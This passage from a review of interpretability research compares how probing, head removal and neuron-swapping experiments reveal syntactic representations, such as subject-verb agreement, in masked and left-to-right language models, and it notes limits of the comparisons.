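Few of these tests allow a fair comparison of masked and left-to-right models.

| Test | Masked or similar models | Left-to-right models | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe scores against BLiMP | RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ELECTRA | 21 models | Best layer |
| Controlled sentences | BERT-large | Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B | Layer 16 |
| Encoding probe | BERT, RoBERTa, ModernBERT | No text model | All |
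| Removing a property | BERT | GPT-2, with another method | All, in BERT only |
| Patching on control sentences | None | Qwen3, Llama-3.2 | From the probe's best layer up |
| Swapping neurons | BERT and multilingual BERT | GPT-2, XGLM | All |

Agarwal and colleagues tested both masked and left-to-right models but fitted one line through all of them, so their result does not show whether probes are a better guide to one kind than the other. Li and colleagues ran the removal test on GPT-2, deleting the 96 of its 144 attention heads that mattered most for a given property. Deleting the heads for named entities harmed word prediction most, but deleting two thirds of the heads also removes much besides the property being tested.

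The neuron test is the closest to a direct comparison. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, developed it for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 and two related models. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, extended it to masked models. In "The doctor near the cars observes it", they computed

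y = P("observe") / P("observes")

at the verb's position, then gave one neuron the value it would have had after "The doctors". The neuron's effect is the relative change in y. If y rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the effect is 0.5.

In both kinds of model, the effects followed a different pattern across the layers when words separated the subject and verb than when the two were adjacent. More neurons took part in the left-to-right models. For adjacent English subjects and verbs, the combined effect was greatest when Mueller and colleagues swapped the top 5.8% of neurons in BERT and 8.7% in multilingual BERT, but 25.0% in GPT-2 and 16.5% in XGLM, a multilingual left-to-right model. They suggest that filling in blanks may lead a model to represent sentence structure differently than reading from left to right does. But GPT-2 and XGLM also had twice as many layers as the BERT models and were trained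 on different text.

In multilingual BERT, swapping the best few neurons had a very large effect, but swapping every neuron at once had almost none. Many of the other neurons had weak effects in the opposite direction. Tests of a masked model's output may therefore underestimate how much of the network responds to syntax.

For left-to-right models, *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) reports that intervening on attention heads that link verbs to their subjects changed syntactic predictions more than intervening on random heads, but on only one of two measures. None of these studies removed or swapped information about supertags, so they leave untested whether either kind of model uses supertags at the layers where probes recover them best.
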